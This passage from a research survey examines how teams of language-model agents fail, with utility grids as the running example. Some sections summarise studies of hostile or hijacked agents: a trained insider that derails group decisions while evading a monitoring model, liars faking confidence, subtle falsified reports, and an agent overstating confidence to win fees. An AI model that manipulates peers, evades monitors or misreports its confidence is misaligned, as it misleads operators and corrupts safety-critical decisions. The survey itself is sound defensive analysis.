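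Later work on groups of agents suggests that training against one danger gives limited protection against others. Besides M3DDPG, Li and colleagues mention a method whose agents withstand disturbed actions but remain vulnerable to false readings. They also applied their tuned settings to ERNIE, a 2023 method for training robust groups, and its robustness rose by 66 per cent compared with the default settings. Special training methods therefore still need careful tuning.

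### Language models on simulated grids

Researchers have also started to test language-model agents on simulated grid faults. Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, divided the work among five agents:

1. The topology agent reads the state of the grid and lists overloads, bad voltages and disconnected areas.
2. The planner, a language model, proposes a combination of switching operations, battery use and cuts in demand.
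3. The executor tries the plan on a simulated copy of the grid.
4. The validator recalculates the power flows. If the plan has not improved matters, it restores the copy and asks for a new plan.
5. The summariser writes an explanation for human readers.

The researchers tested six models as the planner, on networks of up to 69 nodes with as many as 29 simultaneous problems. Four models solved every case, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 63 per cent and GPT-4.1 nano 44 per cent. The fastest model took less than six seconds on average and the largest more than sixteen. These times are short enough to deal with an overheating line but not a cascade like the Iberian one, in which most of the plants disconnected within about 20 seconds.

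These success rates are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues write that their system outperforms traditional approaches, but they compare language models only with one another and leave the comparison with conventional optimisation software to future work. The planner can also place batteries wherever it chooses, which a control room cannot do during an emergency.

The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, July 2026) tests the value of the numerical software more directly. It argues that a language model should never calculate a physical quantity itself, that it should interpret the request and call a trusted solver, and that a separate check should approve the result before anyone sees it. The tutorial compares agents built this way with language models working alone.

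| Task | Language model alone | Agent with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in line flows, 14-node grid (GPT-5.5) | 3.1 MW | 0.003 MW |
| Average error in line flows, 118-node grid (GPT-5.5) | 98.8 MW | 0.003 MW |
| Energy not delivered to electric cars per day (GPT-4o) | 209 kWh | 28 kWh |
| Grid faults fully repaired (GPT-4o) | 3 of 39 | 17 of 39 |

The first three rows mostly show that language models cannot do the calculations that solvers can. The car-charging agent matched the solver exactly on all 20 days of data, and the site's power limit made its 28 kilowatt-hour shortfall unavoidable. On the larger grid, the language model alone was off by about 99 megawatts per line, so it would be useless for deciding whether to move 15 megawatts from T to P.

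Repairing faults is harder because the agent has to choose what to change as well as calculate the effect. With a solver, it repaired 8 of 13 faults on the smallest grid, 6 of 13 on the next and 3 of 13 on the largest, which had only 57 nodes. Larger grids needed more steps than its limit allowed. The comparison also favours the agent with the solver because it could simulate, check and try again, while the model alone had one attempt. Its 17 repairs therefore reflect the benefit of both the solver and the repeated attempts.

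Rojas and colleagues also propose measuring how often an agent succeeds in all of several trials, because language models vary from run to run. An agent that repairs a fault nine times out of ten has a 43 per cent chance of repairing it eight times in a row, if the attempts are independent.

Neither study tests two separate controllers acting on the same grid. Grid-Agent has five agents but only one planner. Suppose the two areas joined by lines T and P each had their own Grid-Agent. Each validator would test one 15-megawatt move on its own copy of the grid, correctly calculate that both lines stayed within their limits, and approve the plan, because its copy would not include the other controller's move. On the real grid, the two moves together would overload P, as before. A shared solver would help only if it received both plans before either took effect.

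### Mobile networks with applications from several suppliers

Mobile networks are moving toward a similar arrangement. An *open radio access network* (O-RAN) lets an operator combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers. A central controller runs separate applications that adjust the network, for example to save energy or spread users evenly. Unlike the groups that Chen and colleagues trained, these applications need not have been trained together or with a shared reward.

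Suppose two overlapping radio cells, A and B, together carry traffic equal to 90 per cent of one cell's capacity. One application saves energy by switching off a cell whenever its neighbour could carry all the traffic at no more than 95 per cent of capacity. It switches off B, and A's load rises to 90 per cent. Another application prevents congestion by switching on a neighbouring cell whenever a cell's load passes 80 per cent. It switches B back on, and each cell's load falls to 45 per cent. The energy application then switches B off again.

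Each application would reach a stable state and meet its target if tested alone. Together they will keep switching B on and off as long as the combined traffic is between 80 and 95 per cent of one cell's capacity, and phones will change cells each time. The operator could stop the loop by lowering the energy application's limit from 95 to 75 per cent, but someone would first have to compare the two rules.

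In this example the controller can detect the conflict because both applications change the same setting. Conflicts are harder to detect when the applications change different settings. One might lower B's transmission power while the other changes the signal strength at which phones switch cells. These requests do not contradict each other, but they affect the same phones. An operator would have to simulate the applications together to find such a conflict, and repeat the test whenever a supplier updates one of them.

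## Experiments: language-model teams that fail without an attacker

Teams of language-model agents are harder to check in advance than mobile-network applications. An operator can compare the rules of two applications before installing them, but language-model agents decide what to do from instructions and from messages they write to one another. Researchers have tested such teams mostly on programming, office work and puzzles, so the measured failure rates do not carry over to a control room, though the ways of failing may.

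### Fourteen ways to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied teams built with seven software frameworks. Experts first read about 150 *traces*, the complete logs of a team's work on a task, and sorted what went wrong into 14 failure modes. Their agreement with one another was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then labelled all 1,642 traces. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, so the shares below contain some labelling errors.

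| Group | Failure mode | Share of all labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeats steps already done | 15.7 |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4 |
| | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8 |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8 |
| | Steps outside its role | 1.5 |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2 |
| | Drifts off the task | 7.4 |
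| | Goes ahead without asking for clarification | 6.8 |
| | Restarts the conversation for no reason | 2.2 |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Withholds information that others need | 0.9 |
| Checking (24%) | Checks the result wrongly | 9.1 |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Ends the task too early | 6.2 |

Two of these modes can combine into an outage. Suppose an electricity company asks its agents to plan how to disconnect "the transformer at Mill Road" on Tuesday, when customers there will need 35 megawatts. The substation has two transformers, which can carry 25 and 40 megawatts. The company means the smaller one, but the agent that writes the switching order picks the larger without asking. A second agent approves the order after checking that it names real switches in a permitted sequence. It doesn't calculate whether the remaining transformer can carry Tuesday's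 load, which would have exposed the mistake.

The shares show how failures divide up and don't measure how often teams fail. Many of the modes, such as repeating steps or acting against their own reasoning, could also affect agents working alone. The three that most clearly need a second party (not asking, ignoring input and withholding information) make up only about 10 per cent of the labels. Most of the teams ran on models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, which is now well out of date.

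The figures also depend on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* quotes an earlier version, based on just over 200 traces, in which misalignment between agents made up 37 per cent instead of 32. More important for infrastructure, all the teams in the study shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three of the modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) do not arise when each agent keeps a private record. Those three account for about a fifth of the labels. Agents belonging to two neighbouring grid companies would keep separate records, so their mix of failures would probably be different.

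### Two meanings of error amplification

To find out what a team adds, researchers have to give a single agent the same tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison, with the same tools and total computing budget for teams and single agents. The April 2026 version covers 260 combinations of model, task type and team structure, with tasks that include financial analysis, web research, software repair and crafting objects in Minecraft.

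They compared four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A *centralised* team has a manager that divides the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, all the agents debate one another. A *hybrid* team has a manager, but the other agents can also exchange some messages directly. In the table, the task-level ratio is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, calculated here from the overall success rates.

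| Structure | Tasks solved (%) | Task-level ratio | Trace-level amplification | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11 |
| Decentralised | 47.7 | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26 |
| Centralised | 46.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 | 28 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44 |

Kim and colleagues give the task-level figure as roughly 1.1 to 1.3, though by these success rates only independent teams fall in that range. Their trace-level figures are much larger because they instead measure the extra computing work caused by poor coordination, which the researchers estimate from the text the agents produce.

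For choosing a team structure, the teams' failure rates and turn counts are more useful than the 17.2 figure. Independent teams failed about 18 per cent more often than one agent, while the other teams did about as well as one agent but took four to six times as many turns. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often, because the single agent failed 53 per cent of its tasks, so a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. It also cannot mean that one agent's mistake spread to the others, because independent agents exchange no messages. The paper's introduction invites both misreadings by describing the figure as mistakes cascading to the final output. In the paper's own statistical model, trace-level amplification did not significantly predict performance (p = 0.66).

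The results behind these averages varied widely by task. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 81 per cent higher than a single agent, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Each crafting step depends on the one before. In one example, a manager assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although only the crafting was necessary. A utility might therefore gain from a team that investigates several possible causes of a fault at once, but a switching sequence is more like the Minecraft tasks, because every operation changes what the next one may do.

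Part of the loss comes from the test's equal budgets, since team members had to divide an average of 4,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) between their own reasoning and their messages. A utility could pay for a larger budget, but that would not necessarily prevent the new errors that coordination creates, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These errors occurred at a rate of 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid ones. Managers did reduce another kind of error, as their teams overlooked established facts at a rate of 8 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in independent teams.

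The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The study's most statistically robust pattern was that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. If this holds for the much stronger models of 2026, there will be less reason to use a team on tasks that one agent can do, though a utility may still need several agents because its sites are far apart.

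### When one error takes over a team

Kim and colleagues' measures compare whole teams, whereas *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracks a single false statement as agents repeat it or rely on it. Its model resembles models of infectious disease. Each agent has an *adoption probability* s, the chance that it currently accepts the statement. In each round, a colleague that accepts the statement persuades the agent with probability β, and an agent that accepts it drops it with probability δ.

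If every agent reads the messages of m colleagues and all start with the same s, the probability in the next round is

s(t+1) = (1 − δ)·s(t) + (1 − s(t))·[1 − (1 − β·s(t))^m]

The first term covers agents that keep the error. The second covers agents that have not accepted it but are persuaded by at least one colleague. While s is small, the formula simplifies to s(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ + βm)·s(t), so the error spreads if βm is greater than δ. In a team of four agents that all read one another, m is 3. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.2, a rare error becomes about 10 per cent more common each round. Doubling δ to 0.4 makes it about 10 per cent rarer each round, and it dies out.

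For less regular teams, the model replaces m with the network's *spectral radius*, which measures how quickly something can multiply by circulating through the network's links. The spectral radius is about 1.7 for a manager and three workers who exchange messages only with the manager, so the threshold is harder to cross there than in a team of four who all read each other's messages.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to the spread they measured in four structures.

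| Structure | β | δ | Agents that had accepted the error at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.67 | 0 | 100 |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92 |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82 |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98 |

The agents almost never dropped the error, so in teams whose messages circulate it was far above the threshold for spreading. With four agents and the decentralised values, βm is 1.11, about 44 times δ. Even if every agent forgot the error after each round (δ = 1), it would still spread, because the agents would persuade each other of it again. Telling agents to reconsider their own conclusions would therefore not be enough in such a team, and engineers would also have to make them less willing to accept unchecked claims.

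The threshold works less well for chains. If messages pass only forward, the spectral radius is zero, so the model predicts that an error will eventually fade. But at a δ of 0.005 that would take hundreds of rounds, and the task ends long before then. A chain of maintenance agents could be well below the threshold and still pass a false reading to the agent that opens the breaker.

To trace the spread under controlled conditions, the researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams with a reviewer. Because agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions, the experiment shows what happens after one agent firmly believes something false, but not how often an agent's passing mistake would spread this far.

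How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In two frameworks where a manager passes messages between workers, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 10 per cent of agents in one framework and 16 per cent in the other. So a dispatcher agent that relays everything between pumping stations can contain a station's mistake but spread its own to every station.

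Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as a team builds on them. This is plausible, since a correction must then undo plans and calculations as well as the original statement. But they did not measure how hard the correction was. They only counted the rounds in which the error was present before someone intervened, and that count naturally rises, from 1.0 to 3.9, when the intervention comes later. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case that partly illustrates how a team builds on an error. In a chain of agents estimating a probability, the later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had real evidence, and the chain ended with a confident estimate that had no basis.

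Their remedy is a program that sits between the agents, splits every message into separate claims, and compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones.

1. If the record supports the claim, the program passes it on.
2. If the record contradicts the claim, the program returns the message to its sender with the evidence and asks for a correction.
3. If the record does neither, the program marks the claim as uncertain or checks it against outside sources, depending on how strict the operator wants to be.

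In the middle setting, the program fully checks uncertain claims only when they come from influential agents such as managers and summarisers. It drops a claim after a fixed number of failed corrections, so the team cannot get stuck. Xie and colleagues report that the program kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs.

They tested it on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, where a fact stays true. On a power grid, a breaker that was open at 10:00 may be closed at 10:05, so a correct new report can contradict a confirmed old one. The record stores the time of each claim, but a control room would also need rules for when a claim expires. A false claim in the confirmed record would be more dangerous, because the program would send back messages correcting it.

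### Sharing a limited supply

Errors spread between agents through messages, but agents can also fail together without exchanging any. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had language models repeatedly share a resource of fixed capacity. For example, four charging depots might share a cable that can supply two at a time. In each round, every depot's agent decides whether to draw power without knowing what the others will do, and the cable is overloaded if three or four draw. Choosing which agents draw extends the problem of choosing a single agent to act.

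Mori and Johnson's benchmark is a rule under which each agent draws power with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With four agents and room for two, that probability is one half, and the cable overloads in 31 per cent of rounds. The language-model agents received recent attendance figures and, in many runs, a personality in their instructions, such as "cautious" or "optimistic". The table compares their overload rates with those of this rule and of a second benchmark, calculated for this report and explained below the table.

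| Who decides | Three agents, room for one (%) | Four agents, room for two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random rule | 25.9 | 31.3 |
| Agents that each play best for their own points | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Cautious agents | 25.0 | not tested |
| Contrarian agents | 70.0 | not tested |
| Agents that follow recent trends | 81.0 | not tested |
| Optimistic agents | 89.0 | not tested |
| Smaller models | not reported | 53.8 |
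| Larger models | not reported | 72.5 |

The second benchmark matters because the experiment told each agent to maximise its own points instead of giving them all a shared goal. An agent won a point for drawing when there was room or for waiting when there was an overload, and lost a point otherwise, so waiting while capacity went unused was penalised as heavily as joining an overload. With four agents, drawing wins if at most one of the other three draws, and waiting wins if all three do. The two outcomes are equally likely when each agent draws with a probability of about 0.65. No agent can then gain by changing its own probability, and the cable is overloaded 57 per cent of the time.

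The smaller models, at 54 per cent, were therefore close to what the scoring encouraged. Much of the gap between them and the random rule comes from the scoring rather than poor reasoning. A utility that rewards each agent for its own depot's supply would create the same problem. The larger models, the optimists and the trend-followers did worse than self-interest alone would explain. After a few quiet rounds, the trend-followers all expected another and drew power at the same time.

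Cautious agents matched the random rule but went long stretches without power. Across all the experiments, the longest stretch averaged 73.5 rounds for the agents that rarely drew power. A depot that stays within every limit because its buses never charge has also failed, and an overload alarm would not detect that failure.

The comparison between larger and smaller models is the weakest result. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personalities and other settings also varied between runs. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. If three or four agents drew power in 72.5 per cent of rounds, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54 per cent of all rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with four agents belonged to a cluster whose average contribution was 21 per cent. Both figures can be right only if they come from different sets of runs.

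The underlying mechanism has better support. Ezaki and colleagues found that copies of the 2026 models they tested also tended to choose alike unless each had its own random number. Mori and Johnson similarly recommend letting language models reason about the situation while a random process makes the final choice.

### Do larger models defer more?

A team can correct one member's error only if another member disagrees. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, claim that larger models are less likely to disagree with each other. They had four agents, each with a role such as risk manager or consumer advocate, decide on 5,760 invented loan applications. In the sequential version, each agent read the earlier agents' opinions, and the last one made the decision.

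They report that agents in teams of small models agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected 20 per cent of errors. Agents in teams of large models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected less than 0.1 per cent of errors. They conclude that the first agent's decision passes through the rest unchanged. If so, a second or third large model reviewing a switching order would correct almost none of its errors.

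Their paper gives no table for these figures, but it reports in detail how much the approval rate changes when the same agents speak in a different order.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate (%) | Highest approval rate (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4 | 95.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 24 | 71.5 | 93.2 | 21.7 |
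| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 21.5 |

Order mattered much less for the two large models, although Bajaj and colleagues write that sensitivity to order "does not shrink with scale". The smaller effect does not by itself refute the claim about deference. If every agent copied the first speaker, the approval rate would depend only on who spoke first, and order would still matter less for the large models if their four roles disagreed less to begin with.

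But complete deference is hard to believe, because Bajaj and colleagues also write that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each decides alone. The first speaker in a sequence sees only the application, as it would alone. If the others always copied it, changing the order would shift the approval rate only by the small differences seen when the roles decide alone, not by the 21.7 points in the table. Either the later agents do change the outcome, or the roles differ more than the paper suggests.

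High agreement can also occur without deference. Two good models may reach the same answer because it is right, and the invented applications contain only a few standard facts, such as credit score and income. To tell the difference, researchers would need to record each agent's decision before and after it read the others' opinions and count how often it gave up a correct answer. The claim also rests on only one small model, and all three models date from 2024.

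In the same experiment, the large Llama model distinguished better between good and poor credit than the small model did when the four agents decided separately and a fifth combined their opinions. The small model approved 98 per cent of all applications, including 95 per cent of those with poor credit. The large model approved 75 per cent of applicants with poor credit and 90 per cent of those with good credit.

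Deference does occur in individual cases. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which a round of mutual criticism led a team to abandon a correct minority view. Teams can also fail to agree even when no member is hostile. For a utility, the safer design is to have each reviewing agent submit its judgment before it sees anyone else's, which has no downside if the large models turn out to be independent.

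### Two weeks of live operation

Most of these experiments ended after a set number of rounds or when the task was finished. An agent working for a utility would run for months. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) came closer by running language-model agents live for two weeks. In one failure, agents exchanged messages in a loop for at least nine days.

Such a loop can arise even when every message is reasonable. If every message prompts one reply, the exchange continues indefinitely without growing, like the overload that moved between T and P. If two agents answer every message, the number of messages doubles each round, and the tenth round alone contains more than a thousand. That many messages could delay an urgent alarm on the same channel. The loop is a severe form of a failure listed by Cemri and colleagues, in which agents do not recognise when to stop.

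A single loop in one trial is little evidence of how often this happens, but similar faults have occurred outside the laboratory. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents with language-model agents in commercial use, including runaway loops and endless retries. Engineers can limit the damage without changing the model, for example by having the message system close any exchange between agents after a fixed number of replies and alert a person. The message system has to enforce the limit because each agent sees only a reasonable request to answer.

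## Experiments: language-model teams with faulty or hostile members

The agents in those experiments were all trying to do their jobs. An electricity or water company also has to plan for an agent that is broken or controlled by an intruder. The proofs about Byzantine agents show that a group can agree as long as fewer than a third of its members are faulty, but they assume that the honest members follow an exact procedure. Language models instead follow a written request to cooperate, and researchers have begun to measure how much of this guarantee still holds for them.

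### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of language models try to agree on a number. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it sends all the others a proposal and a short reason, reads theirs, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it. No number is worth more than another, so the agents have nothing to bargain over.

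| Groups with no hostile member | Valid agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6 |
| Four agents | 46.6 |
| Sixteen agents | 33.3 |
| Smaller model (Qwen3, 8 billion parameters) | 15.8 |
| Larger model (Qwen3, 14 billion parameters) | 67.4 |
| Larger model, no mention of hostile agents | 75.4 |
| Larger model, warned that there may be hostile agents | 59.1 |

When all members were honest, they could have solved the task in one round by following a simple rule, such as adopting the lowest number proposed. The models did not reliably find such a rule, just as copies of one model often failed to find a convention when they had to choose different options. Larger groups did worse, perhaps because they started with more numbers to choose from.

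The warning alone raised the larger model's failure rate from about 25 to 41 per cent in groups with no liar. Groups given the warning also took twice as long to agree. An agent that suspects its colleagues has a reason to wait another round, so a utility that tells its agents to watch for hijacked colleagues should expect slower decisions and more deadlocks even when no agent has been hijacked.

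The exact percentages are uncertain. Berdoz and colleagues report 600 simulations, but twelve combinations of model, group size and instructions, at 25 runs each, total only 300. Both models are also small by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may agree more often.

### Why the groups stalled

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest copies of the larger model. One hostile agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Most failed groups lost liveness, meaning they reached round 50 without agreeing. Hostile agents rarely broke safety by steering a group to a wrong number.

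The rules of the game probably explain part of this. Stopping takes two-thirds of all votes, and the hostile agents can always vote to continue. With three or four hostile agents, the vote passes only if all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round. The honest agents' instructions also contradict each other, since one passage requires all agents to propose the same number and another requires only the honest agents to do so. An agent that follows the first version will never vote to stop while even one hostile agent proposes a different number. Clearer instructions might prevent some of these stalls, but groups with no hostile agents stalled too.

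If agents in a control room stall, existing settings stay in place. That does little harm when they are choosing how much reserve to hold tomorrow, because today's figure still applies, but it can be dangerous when a line is overloaded. If each agent needs three seconds to write a proposal and three more to vote, fifty rounds take five minutes. A cascade as fast as the Iberian one would leave time for only three rounds.

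The agents therefore need a deadline and a fallback rule that names who acts. Otherwise the controllers on lines T and P could repeat the double correction. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a rule that detects when a debate is not converging and passes the most confident individual votes to a person. Its evidence comes from simulation, and the rule helps only if the person has time to read the votes.

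Not all language-model teams stall. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,913 logs in which agents agreed too early, without checking whether the answer was right, and 834 in which the group kept switching between answers. In the number game, agents have no reason to prefer one number over another. On most real tasks, they can unite behind one confident answer. A team that stalls over an arbitrary choice might therefore still rush into a wrong diagnosis.

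### Filtering out the extremes

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2, a small 3-billion-parameter model. A conventional program applied the trimming filter, removing the highest and lowest numbers before any agent saw the list. Without the filter, agreement fell steadily as they added liars. With it, agreement stayed at about 100 per cent on networks where every agent hears every other, even with more liars than the classical bound allows.

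The filter also helped when the group contained no liars. With the filter set for six liars, all ten trials succeeded in each case, whether the group contained none, two or four. Without it, six, three and two of the ten trials succeeded, respectively. When there are no liars, dropping six numbers from each end of a list of about fifteen leaves two or three near the middle, which are almost the same for every agent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the agents a short common list. A conventional program could then take the middle number. For a utility, this suggests having language models make the estimates and ordinary software combine them into one figure.

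The result is weaker evidence of protection against a determined attacker. Thirty successes in thirty trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 89 per cent, and ten successes in ten trials with a rate as low as 72 per cent. The researchers also told some of the lying agents to push the numbers up and others to push them down, but did not tell them about the filter, which removes such extremes.

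The trials did not include liars whose numbers stay within the honest range. The scoring would miss much of the damage such liars do, because a trial succeeds whenever all the honest agents agree on a number, even if the liars have moved the group's reserve from 14 megawatts to 18. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a subtle liar mathematically, as an agent that falsifies its reports only some of the time and never by more than a fixed amount. A pumping station that overstated its reservoir level by 3 per cent in one report out of four would look like a station with a slightly noisy gauge.

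A hostile agent that can write messages has more ways to disrupt a group than one that can only send numbers. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a disruptive insider. They first trained a second model on logs of the honest agents' earlier conversations to imitate their responses, then trained the insider against it. In one test, three honest agents had ten rounds to agree on a number between 0 and 20. The insider cut their rate of agreement from 46 to 14 per cent, although one liar among four is within the classical bound on how many faulty members a group can tolerate.

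The insider also cut the share of correct answers in debates about multiple-choice exam questions from 69 to 25 per cent. A monitoring model flagged it in only 13 per cent of debates, compared with 59 per cent for the strongest earlier attack. The insider remained effective when the researchers added existing defences against Byzantine members. Because it learned mostly from logs, utilities should treat their agents' message records as sensitive.

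Ju and colleagues' defence was much more effective. They trained the honest agents on examples of the attack, rewarding them for keeping the answer they had given when nobody interfered. This largely removed the effect of both attacks, but it could also make agents reject valid corrections from other agents, because accepting one also means giving up their first answer.

### Six traitors out of seven

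*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) reports a more optimistic result. Groups of seven language models could still reach the right answer with six "malicious" members, while the classical bound allows two.

The "malicious" agents in this first experiment were copies of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered normally, without trying to lie, alongside one copy of the stronger GPT-4o mini. The researchers picked ten grade-school sums that the stronger model tended to solve and the weaker one often got wrong. In the groups where every agent could exchange messages with every other, 63 per cent of answers were right before any messages were sent. Even if the stronger agent was always right, the six weaker ones must have been right at least 57 per cent of the time.

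The comparison with the bound is also misleading because Zheng and colleagues measured whether the group's final answer was correct, while the bound concerns whether the honest members reach the same result. A group with only one honest member meets that condition automatically.

The type of task explains part of what remains. An agent that correctly works out a sum on its own doesn't need to count how many others disagree. With an arbitrary number between 0 and 50, agents have no such check and can only compare one another's reports, which is the situation the proofs describe.

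Zheng and colleagues' data support this explanation. The researchers also gave the groups ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo, and the agents had to judge whether to answer. The table shows how many questions of each type, out of ten, the groups of one strong agent and six weak ones got right.

| Layout of the network | Sums | Safety judgements |
|---|---|---|
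| Every agent linked to every other | 9 | 8 |
| Star, strong agent at the hub | 9 | 9 |
| Star, strong agent at the edge | 8 | 1 |
| Layers | 7 | 9 |
| Random links | 8 | 3 |
| Tree | 7 | 3 |
| Chain | 7 | 2 |

The layout made little difference to the arithmetic questions but largely determined the safety judgements, which can't be settled by calculation. With only ten questions of each type, differences of one or two are not meaningful, but the gap between one and nine out of ten is hard to attribute to chance.

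Still, a group can be misled even on questions that have correct answers. In Ju and colleagues' debates, one insider led most groups away from the correct answers to exam questions. When a model gets only about two-thirds of such questions right, its own check is not very reliable.

Agents in a control room can check some decisions by calculation, but not all. An agent can run a power-flow program to check whether a switching plan keeps every line within its limit. But the choice between two equally good plans is arbitrary, and a calculation cannot always show whether a distant gauge is accurate.

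### Confidence that a liar can fake

Zheng and colleagues then weighted each agent's answer by its confidence. In the simpler version, every agent states a confidence between 0 and 1. An agent first adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour, if it has one. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break a tie.

Suppose six controllers recommend moving 15 megawatts, each with confidence 0.9, and a hijacked seventh recommends 60 with confidence 1. In the first step, all six switch to 60. Even without that step, 60 would win the vote, because its average confidence is 1 and the average for 15 is 0.9.

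Lee and colleagues ran this attack with liars that reused an answer from a different question and claimed a confidence of 1. They compared confidence-weighted voting with their own method, in which each agent scores the answers it receives. The table covers groups of seven in which all agents could hear one another. Four agents in each group ran the strong model. The other three were two weaker honest agents and one liar in the first three tests, and three liars in the last.

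| Test | Strong model | Strong agents right before any exchange (%) | Honest majority right, stated confidence (%) | Honest majority right, receiver's scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81 | 49 | 78 |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 83–85 | 17 | 83 |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78 | 0 | 77 |
| HMMT-25, another mathematics competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 10 | 93 |

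Confidence-weighted voting collapsed even though all these questions have checkable answers, so the type of task can't fully explain the difference between the studies. It also matters whether the group's procedure makes agents check the answers.

An agent may overstate its confidence even if nobody has hijacked it. In an experiment in *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language-model agent knew its true chance of success on each task and earned a fee when a user delegated the task to it. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the hard tasks. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of the same problem when a coordinator assigns work based on the confidence that agents report. For example, a maintenance contractor's agent could win more inspection jobs by claiming to be sure.

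Zheng and colleagues' second version estimates confidence from a model's internal activity, using a classifier trained on right and wrong answers, so an agent cannot fool it just by claiming to be certain. On ten sums that the six weaker agents all got wrong, the whole group adopted the one correct agent's answer when all the agents were linked. However, the method requires access to every model's internal activity, which neighbouring grid companies may not give each other. An intruder who controls an agent could also send a false reading.

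The receiver-side method of Lee and colleagues works in rounds:

1. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent solves the problem itself and rates every answer it has received, and its own, from 0 to 1.
3. It drops up to F of the answers that it rated below its own, where F is the assumed maximum number of faulty neighbours.
4. It revises its answer using the ones that remain.

A liar's claim to be certain has no effect, because the receivers ignore it. The network needs to be only (F + 1)-robust, a weaker condition than the trimming filter's (2B + 1)-robustness. The trimming filter has to cut both ends because false numbers can be too high or too low, whereas bad answers should collect at the low end of the scores, but only if the agents score well. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident weak agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

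In the table, the method mostly preserved what the strong agents could already do. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every competition problem alone, but its honest majority was right on only 93 per cent after six rounds of exchange, so those agents would have done better without the exchange. Smaller models gained more. On 500 mathematics problems, the strong agents improved from 68 to 72 per cent and the weak ones from 42 to 55. The method needs 91 calls to a language model for seven agents and six rounds, compared with seven if each agent answered once.

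A lie that answers a different question is also easy to spot. An insider that argues well for a nearly correct answer, like the one Ju and colleagues trained, would be a harder test.

Groups can also weight their members by past accuracy. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) reports that this raised accuracy by 6 to 30 percentage points. In one test on grade-school sums with three hostile agents, a Llama 3.2 team improved from 23 to only 42 per cent. The method also carries a risk, because an intruder who takes over a reliable agent inherits its influence.

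### Networks that contain a faulty member

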